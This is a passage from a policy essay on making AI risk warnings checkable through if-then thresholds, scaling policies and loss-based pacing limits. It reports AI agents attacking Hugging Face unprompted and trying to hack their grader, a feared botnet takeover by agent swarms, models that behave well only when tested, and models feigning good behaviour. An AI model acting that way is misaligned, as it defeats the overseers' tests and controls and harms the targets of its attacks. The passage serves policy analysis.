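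*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) offers material for a better version. Amodei noted that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that is hard to remove, and thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

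That forecast has a deadline of September 2027, but it is about what a swarm "could be capable of", and nobody will let a swarm try it on the real internet. A checkable version would have to be tested on a sealed network. The numbers below are invented, except for the date of the incident.

| Part | Translation |
|---|---|
| Claim about present systems | In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do |
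| Forecast | By 12 September 2027, agents told to spread through a sealed network of 1,000 computers will still control 100 of them three days after a security team starts removing them. The speaker gives this a 40 percent chance |
| Threshold | Agents built on one model manage this in 5 of 20 trials, and also attack something outside their task at least once in 200 ordinary jobs |
| Measure | The company may not give that model's agents internet access, or train a stronger successor, until a corrected version stays below both limits |
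| Responsible body | Outside evaluators based at the company run the tests, and a regulator enforces the result |
| What would lower the speaker's concern | If no model reaches either limit by the deadline, the speaker cuts their ten-year estimate from 10 to 7 percent |

The threshold has two parts because Amodei feared the combination of ability and inclination. A model that could keep control of a network but never attacked one without being asked would still be useful to criminals, and that risk calls for a different rule.

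Checking the one-year forecast is also much more informative than waiting for the catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic gives the takeover a 5 percent chance, and an onlooker finds the speaker and the sceptic equally credible. If the deadline passes without a successful takeover, the onlooker multiplies the speaker's odds by 0.60 ÷ 0.95 and ends up at about 39:61 in the sceptic's favour. The onlooker has then moved 11 points in one year, compared with two points after ten quiet years in the earlier example. If the takeover does happen, the odds become 8 to 1 in the speaker's favour.

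Enforcement is the weakest part, because no American regulator has clear authority to impose such a rule. California's SB 53 offers a partial substitute. It requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, so if the developer wrote the trigger into its framework and then ignored it, the attorney general could seek penalties. But the developer could also rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

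The checkable trigger leaves out much of the original risk. It covers a botnet, which is a much smaller disaster than extinction. The test would miss an AI that gained power by persuading people, or one to which companies and governments gradually handed over their decisions. It would also miss a model that recognised the test and behaved well during it. Even if the model didn't recognise the test, 200 jobs without an attack are compatible with a true attack rate of about 1.5 percent. At that rate, a company that ran a million such jobs could expect 15,000 attacks.

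Translating the warning into a test also makes it dull, and few people will march to Parliament over a result in 5 of 20 trials. The advocate therefore still needs the original warning to explain why the test matters, and should say that the test covers only part of that warning.

### When companies reached their thresholds

In 2025 the approach worked much as Karnofsky had intended. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent in July. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how major developers added safeguards that year because their tests could no longer rule out that their models could help a novice build such a weapon. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had shown that its model could do so.

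The companies acted before they had proof, as a buffer is meant to ensure. But the safeguards also let them release the models on time, so these cases don't show that a company would keep a promise that required it to stop.

Anthropic's record on that promise is less encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company built its original 2023 policy on the if-then principle. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that in version 3, published in February 2026, the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Its reason was that stopping while competitors carried on would not, in its view, make the world safer.

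Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the change. Karnofsky (2026) recalled in an essay also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had wanted commitments to put pressure on companies. He reasoned that a company that had publicly called a model unsafe without certain protections would work hard to have them ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. He didn't think the commitments had to be ironclad for this to work. But in a comment on the LessWrong version of the essay, one reader recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

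Competition is a serious reason, but companies could have foreseen it in 2023. If a company intends to stop only when its rivals do, it should say so from the start. OpenAI did this in April 2025 by adding a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause weakens OpenAI's promise, but outsiders at least know about the clause before they rely on the promise.

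Anthropic has kept changing the details of its policy, with three further revisions taking effect between 29 April and 8 July, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The August risk report then listed updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some revisions probably fix bad definitions, and Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of each version with the last. Still, anyone who relies on a threshold has to keep checking whether it has changed.

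The stated goals that replaced some commitments can be checkable too. In February Anthropic set a goal to match, by 1 January 2027, all participants in its bug bounty programme at finding ways round its weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on 6 October. The goal had a measure and a deadline, though Anthropic judged the result itself.

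### A threshold crossed by forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had reached one of its most important thresholds, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the declaration in an amendment to the company's share prospectus dated 10 November. Anthropic had based it on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in its system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had stated that the model itself did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the declaration is about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

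Declaring a threshold crossed based on a forecast is the best available protection against acting too late, but it is very hard for outsiders to check. METR had unusual access to Anthropic in October to study how much AI was speeding up research there. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

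Outsiders also can't tell whether the threshold led to the costly measures that Anthropic took later. Twenty days after the declaration, the company announced a delay to its next training run. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026) presented the company's actions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as first steps towards laws he wanted, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

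The clearest government action of the year, the June export-control order against Anthropic's models, had no published threshold. Laws contain some simple triggers, such as the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in SB 53. These are easy to check because they depend on the size of a training run, which is only a rough guide to danger.

### When the tests stop working

Conditional commitments depend on tests, and the tests have been getting less useful for this purpose. Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify releases partly by showing that a model's abilities stop short of some level, which they can't show with tests the model has outgrown, as Mythos 5 outgrew METR's. The biology exam, for example,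 was reassuring only while models failed it. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of measure that month. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a 25 percent chance has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it 50 percent has a loss of 0.69. Researchers often convert loss to *perplexity*, which is e raised to the loss. These two models have perplexities of 4 and 2, equivalent to choosing among four and two equally likely pieces. Models can keep improving on this measure long after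 they have passed every exam.

Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but thought a complete system would have to make up for its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.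 A limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on that stage, which has safety problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, described further problems in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any Z in the test text, and because −ln(0) is infinite, it would score as extremely weak and stay within any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. The forecasters also worried that the limit would lead companies to accumulate unused discoveries, which could be stolen or used by the first company to stop complying. Pachocki had not specified who would judge compliance. Larsen and colleagues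 still favoured the proposal, because it would slow AI development and companies could improve the standard over time.

Models could also reach a limit on loss sooner than anyone planned. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two trend lines to the figures for OpenAI's models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If companies had set a limit 0.05 below their best model on this measure, they would have had more than two years to get their monitoring ready at the old rate, but less than four months at the new one.

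Several measures together would be harder to evade than one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last requires a definition of work that improves capabilities, which companies would have an incentive to interpret in their own favor. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather the definition include some harmless work than miss dangerous work. Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

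### Too late, too easy to move, too little understood

Some advocates think the important triggers have already been met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks readers to imagine the commitments they would have written in 2020, and suggests they would have demanded a pause once an AI appeared to deceive people or feign good behaviour. Models have since done such things, or come close, so the essay concludes that companies should pause now.

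Nobody made those commitments, and triggers are easy to choose in hindsight, but the exercise is still useful. Someone who would have been alarmed in 2020 by agents breaking into another company, but isn't now, should be able to explain why. They may have learned that such behaviour is less dangerous than it sounded, or just got used to it.

The objection that companies can move their own triggers is stronger, and Anthropic's record supports it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in late September did not settle this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution"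 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of it as "police yourselves".

Amodei himself wants outsiders involved. His first essay compared evaluators based inside AI companies with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks, and his second called for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that a federal law should set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas, and that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company can't lower a threshold in a statute on its own, though the threshold can still be badly drawn.

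A third objection is that the public may not be ready to accept a shutdown. Suppose a company or regulator has to switch off a model that millions of people use because its agents passed the botnet test. People who had heard only about trials and percentages would ask what was so dangerous, and the company's lobbyists would have an answer ready. Anthropic disclosed its research threshold in a share prospectus, which did little to prepare people for such a shutdown. As Elmore argues about accidents, a crossed threshold will persuade people only if they already understand why it matters.

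### Some groups warn while others draft

Advocates could divide the work, with some groups telling the public about the worst risk and others writing bills, designing tests and meeting officials. Each group would get better at its own job, and people who fear extinction would not have to pretend to care mainly about reporting deadlines.

The arrangement goes wrong if the drafters stop mentioning the danger. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed the call for red lines, named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, in a joint submission to an international consultation. They hoped this would help them gain access to officials, and feared that an official who disagreed with a named risk would ignore the rest. CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, declined to sign and named the risks in its own submission. The joint text may have been a sensible choice for a particular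 audience, but an official can't set a red line without knowing what it is meant to prevent.

A voter who hears one group predict that everyone will die and another ask for incident reports within 15 days might conclude that the first is exaggerating or the second is hiding something. No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond to that combination. The experiments on radical flanks found that a radical agenda alone did not make moderates more popular, so drafters can't count on looking reasonable by comparison. Jones's article also showed that critics readily blame one speaker for what others have said.

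Each group can reduce the confusion by explaining the other's approach. A drafter can tell a legislator that some colleagues want a halt, that the drafter is less certain, and that the proposed test would help show who is right. A campaigner can tell a crowd which test result would make the danger look smaller. Organisations that would rather not raise the risk of extinction themselves can bring a researcher to the meeting to do it.
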